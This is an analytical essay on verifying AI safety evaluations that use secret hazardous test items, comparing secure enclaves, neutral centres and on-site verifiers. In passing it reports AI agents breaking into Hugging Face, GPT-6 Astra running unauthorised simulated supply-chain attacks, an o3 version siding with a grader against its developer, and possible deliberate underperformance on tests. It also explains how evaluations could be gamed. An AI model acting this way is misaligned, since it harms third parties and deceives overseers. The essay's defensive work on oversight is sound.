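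The model's answers may be at least as dangerous as the questions, since a correct answer is what the institute wants to keep from the public. An outsider can recompute the score from a list of right and wrong marks, which is fairly safe to share, but would need the answers themselves to regrade them. Generating new answers creates more hazardous text. Ten runs of the 200 questions would produce 2,000 answers, about 1,240 of them correct, along with any record of the model's reasoning. Rerunning code on tax data, by contrast, produces a few tables that the data centre's staff already know how to check.

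Deletion is also less effective for hazardous test items. The American Economic Association's office can delete a confidential dataset after a check, and no assistant will remember thousands of payroll records. But someone who has graded a clear explanation of how to make a pathogen more contagious may well remember it.

Exposure can also spoil the test, whereas a tax record stays just as useful however many researchers read it. If test questions end up in a model's training data, the model may score well because it has already seen them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. A leak cannot change the score of a model whose weights are already fixed, but it can ruin the test for later models. A verifier who uses the company's ordinary service sends the company every question in readable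 form and has to trust it not to keep them.

Like the test items, the model's weights are confidential. They are valuable and may be dangerous if misused, so companies rarely let outsiders copy them. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark. The verifier therefore needs cooperation from the owner of the test items and the owner of the model, who may not want to show each other anything, although secure enclaves may offer a way around this.

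The company that owns the model also has a stake in the result, because it may need a low score on dangerous knowledge before it can release the model. CASD, by contrast, gains nothing if a paper about dividend taxes is right. A verifier who generates new answers through the company's service depends on the company to supply the same model that the institute tested.

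## Which AI evaluations on secret items have outsiders checked?

Outsiders have run secret test items on several companies' models, but in the cases described here they made new measurements rather than checking scores the developers had already reported. In the most elaborate attempt, in August 2026, Google let two outside organisations test one of its models inside a secure enclave, but nobody published a score. The set-up was meant to stop Google from seeing the questions and the outsiders from seeing the model.

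Suppose a company reports that its model correctly answered 40% of the company's own secret questions about pathogens. To check that score, an outsider needs to rerun the test with the same questions, model version and grader. An outsider who uses different questions is making a new measurement. A score of 55% on those questions would not show that the company had misreported its result, because they might be easier. The new measurement might still be more useful to a government than a rerun, since a company that needs a low score could write questions that its model tends to fail.

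In the table, AVERI is a research institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, MLCommons develops AI benchmarks, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Test | Who supplied the items | Who supplied the model | Who ran the test | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2024 | UK AISI | Anthropic | A researcher, with both sides' approval | How long it took |
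| Llama 3.1, 2025 | University researchers, from public benchmarks | The same researchers | The same researchers | Scores and costs |
| GPT-5's safeguards, 2025 | UK AISI | OpenAI | UK AISI | Roughly how many weaknesses it found |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2026 | MLCommons | Google | AVERI | The method |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2026 | Singapore's AI safety institute | Google | Singapore's institute | The method |
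| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | ARC Prize | OpenAI | ARC Prize | Scores |

### Google's model and the prompts it could not read

AVERI's test used prompts from AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark of how AI systems respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons tests systems on more than 24,000 prompts and has published 1,200 as a demonstration. Trask and colleagues took their prompts from a separate reserve that no model has processed. These prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Their suppliers worked under strict non-disclosure agreements, and few of the experts who had helped define the hazards saw the prompts.

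The AILuminate prompts are probably less dangerous than questions about making a pathogen more contagious. They test whether a model goes along with a harmful request, so they need not contain any dangerous knowledge. The main reason to hide them is to stop a company from training its model on them, deliberately or by accident. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the trial, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare such training to a student seeing the exam questions in advance. MLCommons could replace leaked prompts, but replacing a leaked answer key about pathogens would not undo the leak.

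An enclave normally protects one customer from the cloud company that owns the computer. Here, two customers of the same computer also needed protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires can agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running it, and then send in their balances. The program outputs which of them is richer and deletes everything.

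This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. But Google does not want to show outsiders the code that runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading code. If neither side can read the other's code, neither can tell whether that code will copy its secrets out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list. The code that runs a language model is mostly arithmetic from public libraries such as PyTorch, and a function that adds two tables of numbers cannot send anything over the internet. If the model owner's hidden code uses only functions like that, the evaluator can be fairly confident that it will not leak the prompts. The evaluator can hide its own code under similar rules, but its list also excludes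 functions that would reveal the model.

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The company prepares its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and any grading code.
2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it with PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined. Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks which software it is running.
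4. If they need to fit their code together, they exchange mock versions of the model or the prompts, with the right format but invented contents.
5. Each side uploads its real model or prompts, along with its code.
6. Each side reads the visible parts of the other's code, sees confirmation that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and decides whether to approve the run.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever they chose in advance.

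Trask and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way on a single graphics chip in Google's cloud. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Trask and colleagues report only that the second test used private prompts from Singapore's institute, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

### How much still depended on Google

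The trial did not completely follow its sixth step. To use only approved functions, Google's engineers would have had to rebuild the code that runs Gemini from open-source parts, which they considered too much work. Some proprietary code therefore stayed in the enclave, and AVERI accepted this knowing that no one outside Google could inspect the code or check it against the list.

Google also supplied the enclave's operating system. It publishes the source code and the hashes that an attestation should contain, but outsiders cannot build an identical copy because every build includes a private signing key. AVERI therefore could not check the operating system independently. Google's own services then signed and checked the attestation.

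Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer do not work together against the customer. This is usually a reasonable assumption, since a cloud company has little interest in a customer's data. But in this trial the cloud company, Google, also owned the model, and the enclave was meant to hide the prompts from Google. There is no sign that Google tried to read them. Still, a system meant to stop a dishonest model owner should not rely on that owner to verify the attestation.

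Google, the model's owner, also helped write the paper. Fifteen of the 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. In its announcement, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined thanks Google for some of its early funding. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, said AVERI took no payment for the work, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including Google DeepMind's.

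These ties matter less because the paper describes a method and discloses its weaknesses, rather than claiming that Gemini is safe. But the paper would be more convincing if engineers who had no part in the trial tried and failed to extract the prompts from the set-up.

Trask and colleagues also don't describe any check that the model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use. A company under pressure could upload a more cautious version for the test. The evaluator could catch this if the company had published a hash of the weights it says it serves to customers, but someone would also have to verify that it does serve those weights.

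### The missing score

Trask and colleagues do not report how many prompts they ran or how often Gemini gave a harmful answer. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no results either, so the public learned nothing about how safe the model is. AVERI did send Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, according to MINT Research.

The evaluators may have had good reasons for this. A score from a few prompts would be very uncertain, and publishing one might have distracted from the method. But an institute that wants to vouch for a model needs to agree with the company in advance that it can publish the result, whatever it is. Otherwise the company could encourage publication only when its model does well.

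Even if the score had been published, the trial would not have been a rerun, because no model had ever processed the reserve prompts, so there was no earlier score to match. The score would also have been hard to compare with MLCommons' published grades for other systems, because AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, while MLCommons uses a group of AI models tuned for grading.

AVERI's grading seems to have happened outside the enclave, so the attestation would not cover it. If a staff member misread an answer, the signed record would look the same. Moving the grading into the enclave would help. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a similar design for public agencies that use AI to score grant applications. For each application, an enclave would sign a record linking the text, the model, the scoring instructions and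 the score. Bicakci has not tested the design.

The Canadian government's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to repeat an evaluation or its methods where feasible. By that standard, the trial did reasonably well on its method, because another institute could follow the seven steps. But that institute could not repeat the evaluation without the prompts, the grading instructions and Google's cooperation.

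### Time and computing costs

OpenMined had tried a simpler version in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic, without using real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the test used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of UK AISI's confidential questions.

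A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and the data. Staff from the two organisations reviewed and approved the code, then released the real model and data to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave sent the result to the researcher and shut down. The report gives no score, and five rows of data would have been too few to measure much.

In the trial, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that went to transferring the files, running the test and returning the result. A real test would presumably take much longer to approve, because in 2024 the researcher could see the model's whole design and nobody had anything to lose if the enclave failed. After the 2026 trial, Trask and colleagues again named legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, though they do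 not report how many hours these took.

Computing inside an enclave was still expensive in 2025. Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype by running 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1. They compared an enclave on an ordinary processor with three machines that had no enclave, one of which ran the uncompressed model on a graphics chip.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Graphics chip |
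|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Score on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one. Schnabl and colleagues also report that it cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics chip, but by their own prices the ratio is about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the four-core machine without an enclave. Most of the extra cost over the graphics chip came from running a language model on an ordinary processor, which the enclave they chose required.

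The first three columns are also the closest any of these trials came to a rerun, since the same people gave the same compressed model the same questions on three machines. The scores differ by up to 4 percentage points, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in the model's answers. That explanation is plausible with 500 questions and one run on each machine.

Newer graphics chips can run enclaves themselves. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they cite measurements of Nvidia's chip and did not measure the overhead in their own trial. In a separate test, Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, on eight chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), who work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service, report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. The protection added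 6.7% to the running time in normal use. It added 33.4% when Pour Demain also used software that records what happens inside the model, because that software makes the processor send the graphics chips many more separate instructions and the enclave has to encrypt each exchange. Even the larger increase would be acceptable for an occasional safety test.

The GLM-5.1 run also suggests that a large model can run in an enclave. Google's trial used a model that fitted on one chip and that the company called the fastest and cheapest in its Gemini 2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the model's preview to June 2025, more than a year before the trial. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need many connected machines, which they have not tried yet. Pour Demain used several chips, but its model was already public, so a leak of the model would not have mattered.

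Schnabl and colleagues' design has two useful features that are absent from the account of Google's trial. The enclave publishes its signed result in a public log, so the company cannot hide a bad score. Customers can later get proof that the model answering their questions is the one that was scored. That proof would address the risk that a company submits a specially cautious version for testing, but the company would also have to serve its customers from enclaves.

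Schnabl and colleagues' design can also run the same test on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust. They acknowledge that this makes the result more reliable but the secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one chip could expose the test items and the model. For questions about pathogens, a single well-chosen chip is probably better, because a wrong score is easier to correct than a leak.

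### Benchmarks that their keepers run

Some organisations write a test, keep part of it private and run it on companies' models themselves. They publish far more results than the enclave trials did. ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra on games that it does not publish. MLCommons has published reports on 13 systems tested with AILuminate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that it mostly keeps private.

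A company can then report the keeper's score instead of its own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) takes its result on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize benchmark, from ARC Prize's verified leaderboard. For Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge, Google calculated Gemini's score itself. Readers have better reason to trust the ARC-AGI-2 score, because ARC Prize gains nothing from a high one. But that score does not come from a rerun, because there is no separate score from Google to compare it with.

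ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra came close to checking OpenAI's claim that two settings had tripled an earlier model's score. But the tests used a different model and different games, so they were more like a replication than a rerun. They made OpenAI's general point about the settings more credible, but they could not confirm the score OpenAI reported for the earlier model.

Usually no one checks the keeper's own work either. ARC Prize chooses the games, runs the model and calculates the score, so a second outsider would need access to the private games to rerun the test. This seems tolerable for puzzles, because several companies would complain about an unfair result. It is a bigger problem for tests of dangerous knowledge, because a company whose model received a wrongly low score would have no reason to object.

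Keepers also give up some secrecy. Google's document describes the ARC-AGI-2 items as "semi-private", which is fair because the keeper has to send them to each company's computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of outside testing protect the evaluator's secrets particularly badly. A keeper of puzzles can replace them after a few years, but that would not be enough for a test whose answer key is itself dangerous.

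### Government tests before release

Governments test AI models for the most dangerous abilities. UK AISI develops its own tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and runs them on leading models. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given it access to models before release, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a report by the think tank CEPA. Companies summarise some of this work in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Developers write these cards themselves, so they have a lot of control over what readers learn from them about the outsiders' findings.

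Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users develop biological weapons. CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before release. The institute was testing whether someone could get past the model's refusals, rather than how much the model knows about pathogens. Rerunning an evaluation to confirm a score that OpenAI already had would not have revealed any new weaknesses.

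Readers have little chance to verify it, though. Publishing the methods that got past the safeguards could help people attack other models. Once OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses, even a second institute with full access would have needed the old version of the model to see them. A certificate for this kind of work would have to be based on stored transcripts.

The institute sometimes publishes much more. The list of recent work on UK AISI's website includes a finding from 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. In such an attack, someone tampers with software that other people will install. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Customers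 cannot get that version, so an outsider would need OpenAI's help to rerun the test.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has also published results from versions of OpenAI's o3 that were never on sale. MINT Research reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, a version from late in training sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Apollo was again making a new measurement, using a test it had designed.

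Outsiders have at least examined the records of a developer's own hazardous test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three reviewers working with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the messages the agents had sent each other. The reviewers and OpenAI published separate accounts on the same day.

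The reviewers worked from stored records, as a verifier does when regrading old answers, and did not repeat the test or check a score. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. But they made a public statement about a confidential test under their own names, without having to publish the hacking tasks.

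## Would certification by rerun suit evaluations with hazardous items?

Certification by rerun would suit a hazardous evaluation when a company bases a safety decision on a score from its own secret test. A vetted outsider could rerun such a test at the company's offices today. But a rerun cannot find dangers that the test misses, and it takes time from the few people qualified to look for them.

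Suppose a company writes 200 secret questions about dangerous pathogens and reports that its new model answered 40% of them correctly. Its safety policy requires stronger safeguards before release if the score reaches 50%. An outside verifier reruns the test and gets 41%. If the company and the verifier each averaged ten runs, chance could explain a difference of up to about 3 points. The verifier can therefore certify the score and add that the model scored below 50% on this test.

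The verifier could work at the company, at a neutral centre like CASD, or through a secure enclave.

| | Verifier at the company | Neutral secure centre | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the questions go | They stay on the company's computers | The company deposits a copy | The company sends an encrypted copy |
| Where the model goes | It stays on the company's computers | The company deposits the weights, or runs the model itself and returns the answers | The company sends encrypted weights |
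| Who reads the answers | The verifier and the company | The centre's verifier, and the company if it runs the model | Nobody, unless the parties agree to release some for grading |
| What the certificate could say | A named person reran the test at the company and got 41% | A named person rebuilt the test outside the company and got 41% | A program with a published hash gave 41% on a model and questions with these hashes |

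### A cleared verifier at the company

A company could agree to this arrangement soonest, because neither the questions nor the model would leave its computers. Only one or two more people would learn what a correct answer about pathogens looks like. METR's reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices in a similar way, although they read transcripts and did not rerun a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to company mergers, where a small "clean team" may read a rival's confidential files in an isolated room.

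A company can also limit what the verifier takes away. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which will require audits of large AI developers, lets these developers require that the review take place at their own premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Such limits make sense for pathogen questions, but a verifier who cannot keep notes will find it hard to defend the certificate if someone disputes it later. The company could store a sealed copy of the records, as CASD does after a certification.

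The main weakness is that the company controls the computer, so it could load a more cautious model than the one it plans to release. A published hash of the weights would help. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to compare statistical patterns in the tested model's answers and the public model's, which a verifier could do with harmless questions.

Even so, they expect an audit with months of access to catch carelessness and cherry-picked results but miss sophisticated fraud, so a verifier who visits for a week should not claim to catch more.

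### A neutral secure centre

A verifier working at a neutral centre rather than at the company could rebuild the pipeline from the deposited parts, which would expose a missing setting or an undeclared prompt. One clearance might also cover tests from several companies, much as cascad's accreditation lets it check papers for many journals.

AI companies seem to have little reason to deposit their models, though, whereas CASD already held the tax files for other researchers when cascad was founded. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. A building that held several companies' weights and several sets of pathogen questions would be an even more attractive target. If the company kept the weights and ran the model itself, the centre would have to trust it to use the right version, and the arrangement would lose much of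 its advantage over a visit.

Someone also has to decide what happens after a failed rerun. When cascad works for a journal, the journal's data editor decides, but AI companies have no equivalent. A regulator could make that decision, and a government could also run the centre. But Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and they don't want any single institution to have too much power over AI.

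### A secure enclave

An enclave would expose the dangerous material to the fewest people. The design by Schnabl and colleagues releases only a single overall score. The certificate would also depend on more than one person's word, because anyone could rebuild public software and check its hash. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who finds a mismatch can expose a substituted program.

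However, if nobody reads the answers, nobody will notice if the grader scores them wrongly or the model refuses questions it could have answered. Refusals lower the score, which is what the company wants, but a determined user may find a way past them. A cleared biologist could decrypt and mark a random sample of the answers, but then a person would again have to see hazardous material.

An attestation also shows that a run took place without showing that it was the only one. Suppose the model really answers 45% of the questions correctly on average, with the same chance on each. The standard deviation of one run is

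√(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points

The lowest of ten runs is typically about 1.54 standard deviations below the average, which gives

45 − 1.54 × 3.5 ≈ 39.6%

A company could therefore run the test ten times, publish the lowest score with a genuine signature, and appear to be comfortably below its limit. To prevent this, the enclave would have to either log every run publicly or report the average score over a number of runs that both sides agreed on beforehand.

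The best arrangement depends largely on who wrote the questions. Trask and colleagues designed their enclave to hide an outsider's questions from the model's owner. Here the company already knows the questions because it wrote them, so a visit by a cleared verifier is simpler. If a government institute had written them, the company's own computers would be the wrong place for them, and an enclave would be worth the extra complexity.

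### The published case for outside checks

Brundage and colleagues argue for outside audits of leading AI companies. They say the public cannot judge safety claims from published information alone, because many details have to stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose four levels of audit. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and take much of what the company says on trust. Brundage and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, but they warn that this figure is very uncertain.

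At the second level, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations to confirm that it ran them as described. Their other methods include interviewing staff, reading records of decisions, and trying to break the model's safeguards. This level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Those extra methods matter because an auditor who is right about one test can still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer has many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A certificate for the released model's 40% would not show how an internal version with no safeguards would score.

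Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also ask for more than a rerun would provide. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, they argue that outsiders need to examine a model's internal workings, not just its answers to questions, to find hidden risks.

Many of the people making this case would benefit from it. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes outside audits, and some of his co-authors work for the evaluators METR and Apollo Research. But the proposal acknowledges drawbacks. A start-up might drop a product because it cannot afford an audit, and a legal requirement could burden companies without making anyone much safer. If governments demand more audits than qualified people can carry out, auditors will be tempted to rush them.

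### Too few qualified people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of leading AI models. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20, while UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff. Far fewer people are both qualified to judge an answer about pathogens and allowed to see it.

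A rerun takes less of specialists' time than a new evaluation does. An engineer can install the pipeline, run it and compare the scores without knowing any biology, much as Vilhuber's undergraduates can run a paper's code without judging its economics. The rerun needs a biologist only to mark a sample of the answers. Both would still need clearance, whatever their training.

Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting more people by training academic researchers to work on audits and by letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks, but not lead the work. Recruitment is complicated by the fact that many experts own shares in the companies. The proposal would bar them from leading an audit of a company in which they hold shares directly.

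Small organisations may also decline the riskiest jobs for fear that a company will sue them over a bad result. cascad protects itself by accepting no liability, but a verifier of dangerous models probably shouldn't have blanket protection. The proposal would protect only auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

### The company supplies the test and may pay for the check

A company that wants a low score has chosen the questions, the prompts and the grader, and it may also choose and pay the verifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess can start approving whatever they see, and cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The Illinois act forbids a developer to make an auditor's pay depend on the result, and forbids either to have a financial interest in the other. An auditor might still be lenient in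 the hope of getting more work or access to the next model.

This objection is stronger against a broad audit than against a rerun. An auditor judging whether a company takes safety seriously has much more room to please a client than a verifier who agreed on a tolerance of 3 points before starting and must fail any result outside it. Authors already pay cascad for certificates, and this seems to work because anyone can compare the original and reproduced numbers in its published reports. For a hazardous test, the certificate should likewise give the verifier's score, the number of runs and the tolerance.

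The company has to supply the pipeline, since a verifier who used another one would be running a different test. But the company should not control which of its tests the verifier reruns.

Someone other than the company could also pay. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, a regulator-run fund, and an industry levy, but they recommend none of these yet because little evidence exists on how well they work. They also suggest that an oversight body have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. That would be a useful check on a verifier who is too friendly with a client.

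### Thirty days is a long time

cascad takes 15 to 30 days to certify a paper. By Epoch AI's count, the leading model changed about every seven weeks from February 2024 to June 2026. If a check of that length began on the day a new model took the lead, the certificate would arrive after a third to three-fifths of its typical time at the top.

But people keep using a model after a better one appears, and it remains just as dangerous. The verifier could also start before release, as soon as the company has a final version. Much of the work could happen even earlier, because a company can use much the same biology test on successive models, whereas cascad has to deal with unfamiliar code for every paper. Legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles in the enclave trial, and the parties could do most of that work once and reuse it. For later models, the verifier would mainly have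 to run the test and mark a sample of answers.

An early check creates another problem if the company changes the model afterwards. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the version and settings it covers, and to lapse automatically when something important changes. They admit that nobody has agreed on how big a change must be for a certificate to lapse. A practical answer is for the verifier to run the existing pipeline on the new version and see whether the score has changed.

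### Certifying a weak test

A rerun can make a test result seem more credible even when the test understates a model's ability. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score by changing two settings. A verifier who repeated the test with the original settings would have confirmed the lower score.

The same could happen with the pathogen questions. If the model has a 40% chance of answering each one correctly and a user can ask five times, the chance of at least one correct answer is

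1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

The user would still have to recognise the right answer among the five, and the figure would be lower if the model always failed some questions. Even so, a score of 40% from single attempts could understate what a patient user could get.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is meant to prevent weak tests. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), often calls for companies to use at least the best current methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. According to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), tests must match what potential misusers could do, for example by giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

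A verifier can check this easily, because once the test is running, changing a setting takes little extra work. The agreement should let the verifier choose a few variations without telling the company in advance. The verifier could then certify that the reported 40% reproduced, and that the model answered 58% of the questions at least once in five attempts. The verifier would find it harder to tell whether the model was deliberately doing badly because it recognised a test. That probably requires access to the model's internal workings, which Tlaie and Farrell recommend.

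Without such variations, a certificate for a hazardous test could do harm. Referees and then critical readers can still examine an economics paper with a weak method, but hardly anyone outside the company will ever see the pathogen test.

### Reruns or new tests?

Evaluators might do more good by running their own tests, as UK AISI did when it found weaknesses in GPT-5's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators mostly take their own measurements of models and rarely confirm companies' claims, partly because companies have made few that are precise enough to confirm.

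If a week of a biologist's time could go to only one of the two, a new test would usually be the better use. The choice is seldom that stark, because most of a rerun is engineering work and a verifier can check a sample of tests. Suppose a company reports scores on 12 hazardous tests and the verifier picks three at random to rerun. If the company misreported one score, the chance of picking it is 3/12, or 25%. If it misreported four, the chance of picking at least one of them is

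1 − (8/12 × 7/11 × 6/10) ≈ 75%

Random sampling would therefore probably expose a company that often misreports, but it could easily miss a single false score. A verifier could improve on this by always including the test whose score is closest to the company's limit, where a false number would matter most. Rerunning a test on which the model scored 5% against a limit of 50% is usually less urgent.

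New tests do not fully replace reruns, because a different score on different questions cannot show that the company's 40% was false. If the company used the 40% to justify a release, someone needs to check that number.

### What current rules require

Neither the European code nor the Illinois act appears to require reruns. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign it must have independent outsiders assess their models, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The outsiders need not repeat any of the company's own tests. The Illinois act requires an audit of procedure. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor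 every year to judge whether they have complied with the act and to assess their internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign the report. California and New York have similar laws but do not require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor in Illinois who doubted the 40% could arguably ask to repeat the test, because the act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. But the act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company could pass the audit even if its score failed to reproduce.
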